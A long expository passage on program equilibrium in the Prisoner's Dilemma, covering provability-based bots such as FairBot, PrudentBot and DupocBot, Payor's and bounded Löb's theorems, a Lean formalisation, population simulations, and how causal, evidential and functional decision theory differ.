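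CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. DefectBot fails the first, so both players defect and PrudentBot gets 1. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second check, and the first then works as it does between two FairBots. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, and gets 2 against the copy. These are the payoffs the nested rule was meant to produce. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot.

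The second check needs the stronger system because of level 0:

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects |

FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if it found a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof could exist only in an inconsistent system, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this because its extra axiom excludes level 0, and FairBot and PrudentBot always defect against DefectBot from level 1 upwards.

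If PrudentBot used plain PA for both checks, it could never prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, so the two copies would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues note that using a system even stronger than PA+1 for the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk, since the first check is the one that prevents exploitation.

PrudentBot's second check is still only a substitute for your response function, because you may treat DefectBot differently from how you would treat me if I defected. For example, your program might defect if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise cooperate. It passes both of PrudentBot's checks, so if I submit PrudentBot, we each get 2. I could have had 3 by submitting DefectBot with one extra space in its code.

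### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem takes some work to prove, and the proof involves a specially constructed sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a related result that needs no such sentence:

**If PA proves □(□X → X) → X, then PA proves X.**

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains this by letting X mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □X → X says that the group is *trustworthy*: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma's condition says that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines, each of which PA can prove:

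1. X → (□X → X). (If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.)
2. □X → □(□X → X). (If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.)
3. □(□X → X) → X. (This is the condition of the lemma.)
4. □X → X. (From lines 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy.)
5. □(□X → X). (Since PA has proved line 4, it can prove that line 4 has a proof.)
6. X. (From lines 5 and 3, the group cooperates.)

The argument uses only two facts about □. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof, and if an implication and its "if" part both have proofs, so does its "then" part. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a large family that includes many logics in which □ doesn't mean "is provable".

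Andrew Critch applied Payor's lemma to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Suppose three players each have a proof system that includes PA. Let X be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □X now mean that all three systems prove X. Each player cooperates if their own system proves □X → X. If all three systems prove this, all three players cooperate, so □(□X → X) → X. This is the condition of the lemma, so everyone cooperates.

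Each player could instead look for a proof that the other two will cooperate. This also works, but the proof is longer and has to represent what one player proves about another's proofs about the third. Critch estimates that his method takes about a third as many lines as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

A reader of the post worried about the "if … then" inside the box. □X → X is also true when X has no proof, so players who could prove that no argument for cooperating exists would cooperate anyway, which seemed self-destructive. The reply was that such a proof is impossible, because PA can't prove that any sentence has no proof. The same fact protected the longer forum sentence.

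With two players, the corresponding rule is A ⇔ □(□A → B), which means I cooperate if and only if I can prove that, if my cooperation is provable, you will cooperate. Another reader showed that this rule is unexploitable and equivalent to A ⇔ □B, so it is FairBot with a different account of how it reaches its decision.

One participant in the discussion preferred that account. They thought that provability is self-fulfilling in the Löbian argument, whereas players should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. The new rule at least starts by supposing that I cooperate and then works out what you do. I have some sympathy with this view, but "if … then" is still a material conditional here, so the supposition doesn't tell me what you would do if I defected, which is why the rule still cooperates with CooperateBot.

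A more practical reason to prefer Payor's lemma is that it may still work when players are uncertain. *Comparing Payor and Löb* reads Löb's theorem as saying that I can't trust my belief in X unless I already believe X. That is false of probabilities, since I can be confident that my estimate of X is accurate even when the estimate is low. The post also argues that Löbian cooperation is fragile, because the difference between PA and PA+1 can decide whether players cooperate. PrudentBot's second check is an example, although FairBots tolerate such differences well. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proves a version of the lemma for probabilities, but its author was not yet satisfied that the assumptions were reasonable.

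### Why no rule is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against the other opponents considered so far. But it isn't the best possible program, and it is hard even to define "best". For any program I submit, there could be an opponent that cooperates with every other program but not with mine.

One way to try to exclude such arbitrary opponents is to consider only *modal agents*, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot whose choices depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. This rules out CliqueBot, whose choice depends on the opponent's text, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles that remain.

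Modal agents can also punish one another. If two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates with you if it can prove that you cooperate with *DefectBot*. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1.

Some faults don't show up when a program plays only against modal agents. JustBot cooperates with you if it can prove that you cooperate with FairBot, not JustBot itself. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everyone else can therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot alike. So a program that looks optimal against modal agents might be easy for other programs to exploit.

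The last obstacle is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on a perverse opponent. WaitFairBot is a family of programs that behave like FairBot after a delay. The version with delay K defects at levels 0 to K, whatever you do. Above level K, it cooperates if you have cooperated at every earlier level from K upwards. Up to level K it is indistinguishable from DefectBot, so if your program has settled on defecting against DefectBot by then, it also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates. CooperateBot gets 2 against every version. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A version of PrudentBot that waited longer before defecting would only raise the K at which this happens.

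The problem can be worse in other games. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* considers matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents on one side, there is a modal agent on the other side that beats all of them. Randomising doesn't help, because there are only as many modal agents as there are whole numbers. Some finite set of them therefore accounts for nearly all of the probability in any random choice, and one opponent beats that whole set. Each side can almost certainly win against any fixed strategy of the other, so no equilibrium exists.

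Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet. Some players ignore predictions and others use them sensibly, but nobody is likely to write TrollBot except to make a point. Barasz and colleagues would like to turn this into a theorem but don't know how.

### Should a player exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot is an improvement on FairBot only if defecting against CooperateBot is right. One could equally see it as a virtue that FairBot returns the cooperation of players that cooperate without checking what it will do.

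Barasz and colleagues think that this objection comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. They ask us to imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, from where it might spread more widely, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody thinks that the patient should infect their friends to return the favour. Barasz and colleagues also quote the economist Ken Binmore, who held that rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play. (Binmore himself thought it irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all.)

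The example persuades me about viruses. Barasz and colleagues concede that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if we cared about its welfare as we do about our friends'. Caring about its welfare would change the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The first case is the difficult one, because in a program game a person always chooses the program. Suppose you submit CooperateBot because you correctly predict that I will submit FairBot. We both get 2. If your choice had stayed the same, I would have got 3 by submitting PrudentBot. But if you would have predicted that too, you would have submitted FairBot, and I would still have got 2. PrudentBot can prove that your program's cooperation doesn't depend on mine, but your choice of program may still have depended on what you expected me to submit, and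 nothing in CooperateBot's code shows that.

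## Running the check with limited proof search or partial information

FairBot defects if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, but a program that works through an endless list of proofs never finds out that there is none. *DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit *k* on the length of the proofs it considers:

A ⇔ □ₖB.

Only finitely many proofs have *k* symbols or fewer, so DupocBot always finishes. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable, whatever *k* is.

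### Why a limit seems to prevent cooperation

Suppose we both submit DupocBot with the same limit of *k* symbols per proof. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. It seems that any such proof would have to describe my program finding a proof about yours, which describes yours finding a proof about mine, and so on, but a text of *k* symbols can't contain endless nesting.

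The proof can't follow your program's search step by step either. With an alphabet of ten symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols, there are 10^1000 texts of the maximum length alone, so a proof that checked them one at a time would be far too long for my program to consider. It therefore looks as if both searches fail and we both defect.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) argues that the two programs cooperate after all if *k* is large enough. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement φ[*k*] that mentions the limit, such as "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

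**If the proof system proves □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for all sufficiently large *k* at once, then for all sufficiently large *k*, φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols.**

For two copies of DupocBot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols.
2. Each copy is looking for exactly this proof, so each finds it and cooperates.
3. Therefore □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*]. The reasoning is the same for every *k*, so one proof covers all of them.
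4. By the theorem, a short enough proof of φ[*k*] exists once *k* is large enough. Both copies find it and cooperate.

This proof only has to mention the search limit, *k*, and doesn't record either agent's search. A limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and a limit of a billion takes 30. As *k* grows, the space available for the proof grows much faster than the space needed to write *k*.

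The theorem also requires the system to have a reasonably short proof that a given proof exists. Critch assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

### How large the limit must be

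The theorem guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate when *k*, the limit on proof length, is above some threshold. It doesn't give that threshold, and nobody has calculated a value of *k* that is certain to be enough in a standard proof system. Both copies defect if *k* is smaller than the number of symbols in the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. Even for DupocBot against CooperateBot, Duclaux and colleagues prove cooperation only for "sufficiently large" *k*.

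The general argument is a poor guide to practical limits, as a rough calculation shows. If a proof needed (log₂ *k*)^16 symbols, it would fit within *k* symbols only once *k* exceeded about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. This figure is illustrative, and the real threshold could be far lower, but a bound of this kind wouldn't help anyone choose a limit for a working program.

Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem for mathematicians. The general problem is to find how much longer the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than a given proof of its hypothesis. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, running the search, and recording the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate.

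Levine also asks for a threshold based on "the repaired cooperation argument", which presumably means the argument for cooperation using the corrected hypothesis of Critch's theorem. In July 2026, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the theorem's 2019 journal proof while checking this open problem for Levine. The model proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the hypothesis later that month. To calculate a numerical threshold from the repaired argument, someone would first have to show that a specific proof system meets a technical condition on proof lengths, and then keep track of every constant.

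### Checking the results in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, for a system consisting of Peano Arithmetic and two extra symbols that stand for the actions. Their work contains 11,000 theorems and about 159,000 lines of Lean, of which about 96,000 establish how long a proof that another proof exists needs to be, which Critch had assumed. So for this system, the result that two DupocBots cooperate doesn't depend on the proof with the gap.

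Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program's match against its own copy. Of these, 69 were settled by proving theorems about the programs, because running the searches would take far too long.

The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, including most of the proofs, over about two months. Readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. But Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the intended game, so readers still have to examine the ten basic definitions that the results depend on. The models were used to prove what the programs would do, not to choose programs to submit.

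The work also corrected an error. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection:

¬A ⇔ □ₖ(A → ¬B).

DIMCID defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough, although its rule sounds like a sensible precaution and they stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose I am DIMCID and there is a proof that I defect. Then A is provably false, which makes A → ¬B provably true whatever you do. I find a proof of it, so I defect. This means "I defect" is true if it has a proof, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The problem again comes from the material "if … then", which doesn't capture how you would respond to cooperation.

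### When one player simulates and the other proves

In his 2022 note on robust program equilibria, Oesterheld showed that proof and simulation can work together, with me proving things about your program while you run mine. Suppose I submit FairBot and you submit the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs my program and copies its move.

If my program cooperates, yours does too, whether it cooperates unconditionally or copies mine. So any proof that mine cooperates extends to a proof that yours does. My program would find the longer proof and cooperate. "My program cooperates" therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and both programs cooperate.

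If ε is at most ½, this pair is also an equilibrium, because neither program lets its opponent get more than 2. If my search has a limit, it must be high enough to allow the extra steps about your program.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, is harder to predict. Suppose I submit DupocBot and you submit CupodBot, with the same proof-search limit. Duclaux and colleagues found the outcome without working out what either program's search contains.

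Their proof system has one symbol for "cooperate" and another for "defect". An axiom states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. If we exchange the two symbols throughout a valid proof, we get another valid proof of the same length. (The system must also name programs in a way that responds to the exchange, so that the name of DupocBot turns into the name of CupodBot. A plain code number would stay the same.) The rest of the argument is short:

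1. Exchanging the two actions throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
2. So exchanging the actions in our match gives the same match with the players' seats reversed.
3. The exchange also reverses what each program does. Whatever DupocBot does against CupodBot, CupodBot must therefore do the opposite against DupocBot.
4. Exactly one of them cooperates. It can't be DupocBot, which never cooperates with a defector.

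So I defect, you cooperate, and I get 3 while you get 0. This holds for every limit *k*, however small. The proof relies on a system that treats the two actions symmetrically, but the result doesn't seem to depend on that choice, because the level-by-level method for unlimited proofs gives the same outcome. For A ⇔ □B and B ⇔ ¬□¬A, A is true only at level 0, and B is true at every level above it.

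CupodBot loses because it can't find a proof that I defect, even though you and I can see that I do. I defect only because my own proof search finds nothing, so a proof that I defect would have to show that my search fails.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

A claim such as "the two DupocBots cooperate" is true because a proof of it exists, and the bounded theorem shows that the proof fits within the limit. The theorem doesn't show this for claims that are true because a proof search fails.

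One of the programs in the Lean work, DBot, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that DBot cooperates. That proof would have to show that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, meaning that no proof of *k* symbols or fewer shows that DefectBot cooperates. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and exploits DBot. Duclaux and colleagues don't know which happens. DBot can establish that the search fails by running DupocBot to the end, but DupocBot may be unable to prove it within *k* symbols.

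When a search for a proof of at most *k* symbols fails, there isn't always a proof of that failure within the same limit. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because the proof would be correct, yet finding it would make the program cooperate. So the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would amount to a proof that the program defects, so if it had at most *k* symbols, the program would have found it.

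The extra length that a proof of failure needs is closely tied to consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that one sentence has no proof of up to *k* symbols comes close to showing that no contradiction has a proof of about that length. Peano Arithmetic can prove such a statement for any particular length, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest such proof grows at least as fast as some positive power of *k*. It is an open problem whether about *k* symbols are enough, and all nine unsettled pairings depend on the answer.

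The problem affects PrudentBot too. When the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot's second check again requires a proof that a search fails, which is why the unlimited version needed PA+1. If both checks have the same limit *k*, two copies of PrudentBot cooperate if the proof of failure fits and defect against each other if it doesn't. The same is true when PrudentBot meets DupocBot. Giving the second check a much larger limit than the first should help, because the system can verify a particular failed search by going through the candidate proofs. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the first limit, so this could require a great deal of computation.

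### Eight programs in a population

A pair of DupocBots and a pair of DefectBots are both equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues studied which kind of equilibrium a population would reach if successful programs became more common. They used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, DBot, TitForTatBot, OBot and EBot. TitForTatBot makes the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot.

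Their payoffs differ slightly from ours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets −1. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but it now raises the other player's by 3. For pairings with an unknown outcome, they assumed that the proof of failure doesn't fit.

If players may choose among the eight programs at random, the equilibria fall into three groups:

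| Group | An example of what both players submit | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. For example, both players can submit CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as a player gets by cooperating. If the players submitted CooperateBot more often, switching to DefectBot would be profitable.

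In the population model, programs meet at random, and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one. In 955, it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and in 8 it was the only program left.

The result depends somewhat on the available programs. With two added programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular target, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unknown pairings, 95.9% did. Most of these populations start with many conditional cooperators, so the simulations don't show that cooperation would spread from a few DupocBots in a population of defectors. In some of the runs that didn't reach full cooperation, DupocBot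 was still rare after a very long time because it earned almost nothing except when it met a copy of itself.

### Knowing only part of the opponent's program

So far, each program has had the opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only probabilities for which program the opponent might be. If you submit DupocBot, my program might receive a signal that gives DupocBot a probability of 60% and divides the remaining 40% among similar programs.

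A program then needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. In the experiment, it works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if their combined probability reaches a threshold, called its *caution*. With a caution of 0.8, for example, the signal must give these opponents a combined probability of at least 80%. DupocBot loses its guarantee under this rule, because it may prove that all the likely opponents cooperate and still be facing an unlikely one that defects.

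The experiment measures *transparency* as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. Signals could blur together either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. For signals based on behaviour, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels:

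| Caution | Transparency needed | Bits, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

With a caution of 0.8, the outcome changes abruptly between transparencies of 0.47 and 0.48. At 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, nearly all populations end in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling. With signals based on code, a transparency of 0.07 was enough at a caution of 0.5, but full transparency was again necessary when programs required certainty. The single sharp threshold depends on the assumption about unknown pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but the change is less orderly.

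Suppose that I can always replace my program with another that looks the same to you but takes whichever action I want in our match, and that you can do the same. A theorem shows that partial information is then useless. If neither of us randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

To see why, suppose we both cooperate in equilibrium. If I switch to a program that produces the same signal but defects, your program still cooperates, and I get 3 instead of 2. I gain by switching, so we weren't in equilibrium. This is the dominance argument again, and here your action does stay fixed when mine changes, because you can't observe the difference.

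If you test my program on a known list of inputs without reading its code, I can submit one that behaves well on all of them and defects on the input it receives in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this because it tests my program only on the input from the real game.

The theorem also shows that the amount of information matters less than what it is about. Suppose there are 16 programs in eight pairs, and the two programs in each pair look identical but always act in opposite ways. A signal that identifies the pair provides 3 of the 4 bits needed to identify the program, so the transparency is 0.75, well above the 0.48 that was enough for fairly cautious players in the experiment. But without the fourth bit, a player can't tell whether the opponent will cooperate, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome unless the players randomise.

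## Deciding whether to follow the rule: causal, evidential and functional decision theory

If I hold your action fixed, defecting gets me 1 more than cooperating, however good our programs are at reading each other. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) disagree about when I should hold your action fixed.

### The three formulas

All three theories score an option by its *expected utility*. For each state the world could be in, I multiply the payoff I would get by the probability of that state, and then I add up the results. The theories disagree only about which probability to use. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the three formulas in one notation. Slightly simplified, they are:

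- **EDT:** U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)
- **CDT:** U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(Act = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)
- **FDT:** U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(F = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is the option I am scoring, *s* is a state of the world, and Σ means that I add the terms for all the states. My payoff from *a* in state *s* is u(*a*, *s*). The probabilities work as follows:

- P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* given the news that I do *a*. An onlooker who hears about my choice would use it.
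- P(*s* | do(Act = *a*)) is the probability of *s* after an intervention that sets my physical act to *a*. An onlooker who watches a hypnotist make me do *a* would use it.
- P(*s* | do(F = *a*)) is the probability of *s* after an intervention on F, the output of my decision function given what I believe, want and have observed. This intervention changes the output wherever anyone or anything computes the function.

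So FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function rather than on the act. Changing the output changes my act, which follows from it, and also any prediction that someone made by working out what the function would output. Like the other two theories, FDT recommends an action, not a better decision function.

In our game the only state that matters is your action, so the formulas simplify. Let *c* be the probability that you cooperate on the supposition that I cooperate, and *d* the same probability on the supposition that I defect. Cooperating scores 2*c* and defecting scores 1 + 2*d*, so I should cooperate if *c* − *d* is more than ½. Spohn's dependency equilibria involve the same comparison, with *c* and *d* calculated as in EDT.

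### Newcomb's problem and the psychological twin

The standard test case for these theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. I can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that I would take only box B.

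Let *a* be 1 if I leave box A and 0 if I take it, and let *b* be 1 if box B is full and 0 if it is empty. I receive

1,000 + 1,000,000*b* − 1,000*a*

dollars. This has the same form as 1 + 2*b* − *a*, my payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with leaving box A in the role of cooperating. If *p* is the probability that box B is full before I consider my options, the scores in dollars are:

| Theory | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
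|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| CDT | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 |
| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 |

An EDT player treats leaving box A as evidence that box B holds the money. A CDT player reasons that the choice can't change what is already in box B, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. The predictor usually foresees this, so CDT players average only $11,000. An FDT player reasons that the predictor worked out what the player's own decision function would output, so a different output would have meant a different prediction.

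FDT doesn't recommend leaving box A just because a predictor has a good record. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT player then takes both boxes, since the prediction doesn't depend on the player's decision function. (An EDT player who knows their own eye colour should do the same. Once they know it, their choice tells them nothing more about the prediction.)

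The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose that you are in another room, with the same information as me, and reason exactly as I do. For a CDT player, *c* and *d* are equal because my choice can't affect yours, so I defect. For an EDT player, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0 because my choice reveals yours. For an FDT player, they are also 1 and 0, because we both compute the same function, and when I suppose that its output is different, I suppose it for both of us. Two CDT twins therefore get 1 each, while two EDT or two FDT twins get 2 each.

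An FDT player who has concluded that both twins will cooperate can be almost certain that the other will cooperate and still expect only 1 from defecting, not 3. To consider defecting, the player has to suppose that the decision function outputs "defect", and on that supposition the other twin defects too. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about Newcomb's problem.

### Three opponents who match 80% of the time

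An exact twin is an extreme case, and it doesn't separate FDT from EDT. Consider instead three opponents who each match my choice 80% of the time, but for different reasons:

- The *copier* sees my move and copies it with probability 0.8. Otherwise the copier does the opposite.
- The *emulator* has read my decision function. With probability 0.6 the emulator runs it and does whatever it outputs, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. We match with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
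- The *classmate* is the other pupil from the earlier example of a shared teacher, except that each of us now follows the teacher's advice with probability 0.887 instead of 0.9. We match with probability 0.887² + 0.113², which is also about 0.8.

If I count the match, *c* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2. Cooperating then scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and defecting scores 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. If I don't count it, *c* and *d* are equal and defecting is better by 1.

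| Opponent | Link | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | causal | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Emulator | logical | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Classmate | correlation only | defect | cooperate | defect |

If a hypnotist made me cooperate, the copier's choice would change too, so even a CDT player counts that match. The emulator's choice would not change, because the emulator runs my decision function and doesn't observe my act. A different output of that function would change 60% of the emulator's choices, so an FDT player counts this second match and a CDT player does not. Neither the hypnotist nor a different output would change what our teacher told the classmate, so only an EDT player counts the third match.

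We can also ask what players who follow these theories would earn. Suppose a player chooses by their theory alone, so the teacher's advice no longer influences the choice. The classmate still follows the advice and cooperates half the time, whatever the player does.

| Opponent | CDT player | EDT player | FDT player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Emulator | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Classmate | 2 | 1 | 2 |

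The FDT player has or ties for the highest average in every row. But the last row is a little unfair to EDT. The 80% figure describes pupils who act on their teacher's advice, and an EDT player who decides by applying the theory instead has no reason to think the figure still applies. Even pupils who act on the advice may notice which way they lean before choosing. If that inclination already reveals the advice, the choice adds no evidence about the classmate, and EDT recommends defecting. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the felt urge that reveals the common cause. EDT counts a correlation only if it remains after I have taken into account everything I know about myself.

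### The 75% threshold

An opponent who matches me with probability *q*, whichever action I take, cooperates with probability *q* if I cooperate and 1 − *q* if I defect. If I count the match, the scores are

- 2*q* for cooperating,
- 1 + 2(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* for defecting.

Cooperating is better if 4*q* is more than 3, so the threshold is 75%. At exactly 75% both options score 1.5.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If cooperating lowers my payoff by *k* and your cooperation raises it by *g*, the threshold is ½ + *k*/(2*g*). In our game *k* is 1 and *g* is 2, so the threshold is 75%. In Newcomb's problem *k* is $1,000 and *g* is $1,000,000, so the threshold is only 50.05%. A mediocre predictor is therefore enough to make one-boxing attractive to an EDT or FDT player, while a Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate stakes requires a fairly close match between the players.

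For the emulator, *c* − *d* is the probability that it runs my function, so I should cooperate if that probability is more than ½. What the emulator does the rest of the time doesn't affect my decision. Suppose it always cooperates when it doesn't run my function, instead of tossing a coin. Then *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.4, so cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1.8. The advantage of cooperating is still 0.2, although we would match 100% of the time if I cooperated and only 60% of the time if I defected.

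A high rate of matching is not in itself a reason to cooperate. If I always cooperate with CooperateBot, we match every time, but I could defect without changing what it does.

### FDT is not the conditional rule

FDT and the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" recommend different moves against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The rule says to cooperate because CooperateBot does. For an FDT player, *c* and *d* are both 1 against CooperateBot, so the player defects and gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. The FDT player bases its decision on whether the opponent's choice depends on its own, rather than on whether the opponent will cooperate.

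The matching rule and FDT also differ when a player faces a twin. Two players who promise to match each other have no way to select mutual cooperation over mutual defection. An FDT player compares the payoffs, 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

FDT is much closer to the nested rule, under which I cooperate if and only if you would cooperate if and only if I did. Suppose you know the output of my decision function and apply one of the four response functions to it. I do better by cooperating only if you match my output, so an FDT player cooperates with a matcher and defects against the other three. These are the choices of DDCD, the form of the nested rule in Nigel Howard's metagame. In the metagame, we had to assume that your response function was fixed and that you would respond to my action. Under FDT, the response can go through a prediction or a shared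 computation, so the theory can apply when neither of us sees the other move.

But the nested rule covers only opponents who respond to me in one of these four ways, which leaves out an emulator who runs my function 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. An FDT player can work out what to do against this emulator from the payoffs. Here *c* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.3. Cooperating scores 1.4 and defecting scores 1.6, so the player defects.

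FDT is a method of evaluating options, and a conditional rule is one option it can be used to evaluate. Whether an FDT player has good reason to adopt the nested rule, or to submit a program that carries it out, depends on the situation and the payoffs.

### Choosing a program and choosing an act

CDT players defect in the one-shot game, but they don't necessarily submit DefectBot in a program game. Your program reads the file I submit, and its action depends causally on what it reads. If someone swapped my file for a different one before your program read it, your program might act differently, so CDT takes that response into account when I choose what to submit.

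Suppose I think that you have submitted FairBot with probability 0.5, CooperateBot with probability 0.2 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. A CDT player treats these probabilities as fixed and scores each possible submission:

| My submission | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
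| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 |

CDT recommends PrudentBot, or FairBot if PrudentBot isn't available. More generally, FairBot is a better choice than DefectBot whenever the other player is more likely to have submitted FairBot than CooperateBot. Program equilibrium is defined by the same kind of comparison, so the results about FairBot don't require accepting FDT.

MacDermott and colleagues explain this more generally by separating two features of FDT that are easy to confuse. An FDT player evaluates decision rules without first updating on their observations, and uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. They call a theory with only the first feature *updateless CDT*.

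| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | take both boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | take only box B | defect |
| FDT | take only box B | cooperate |

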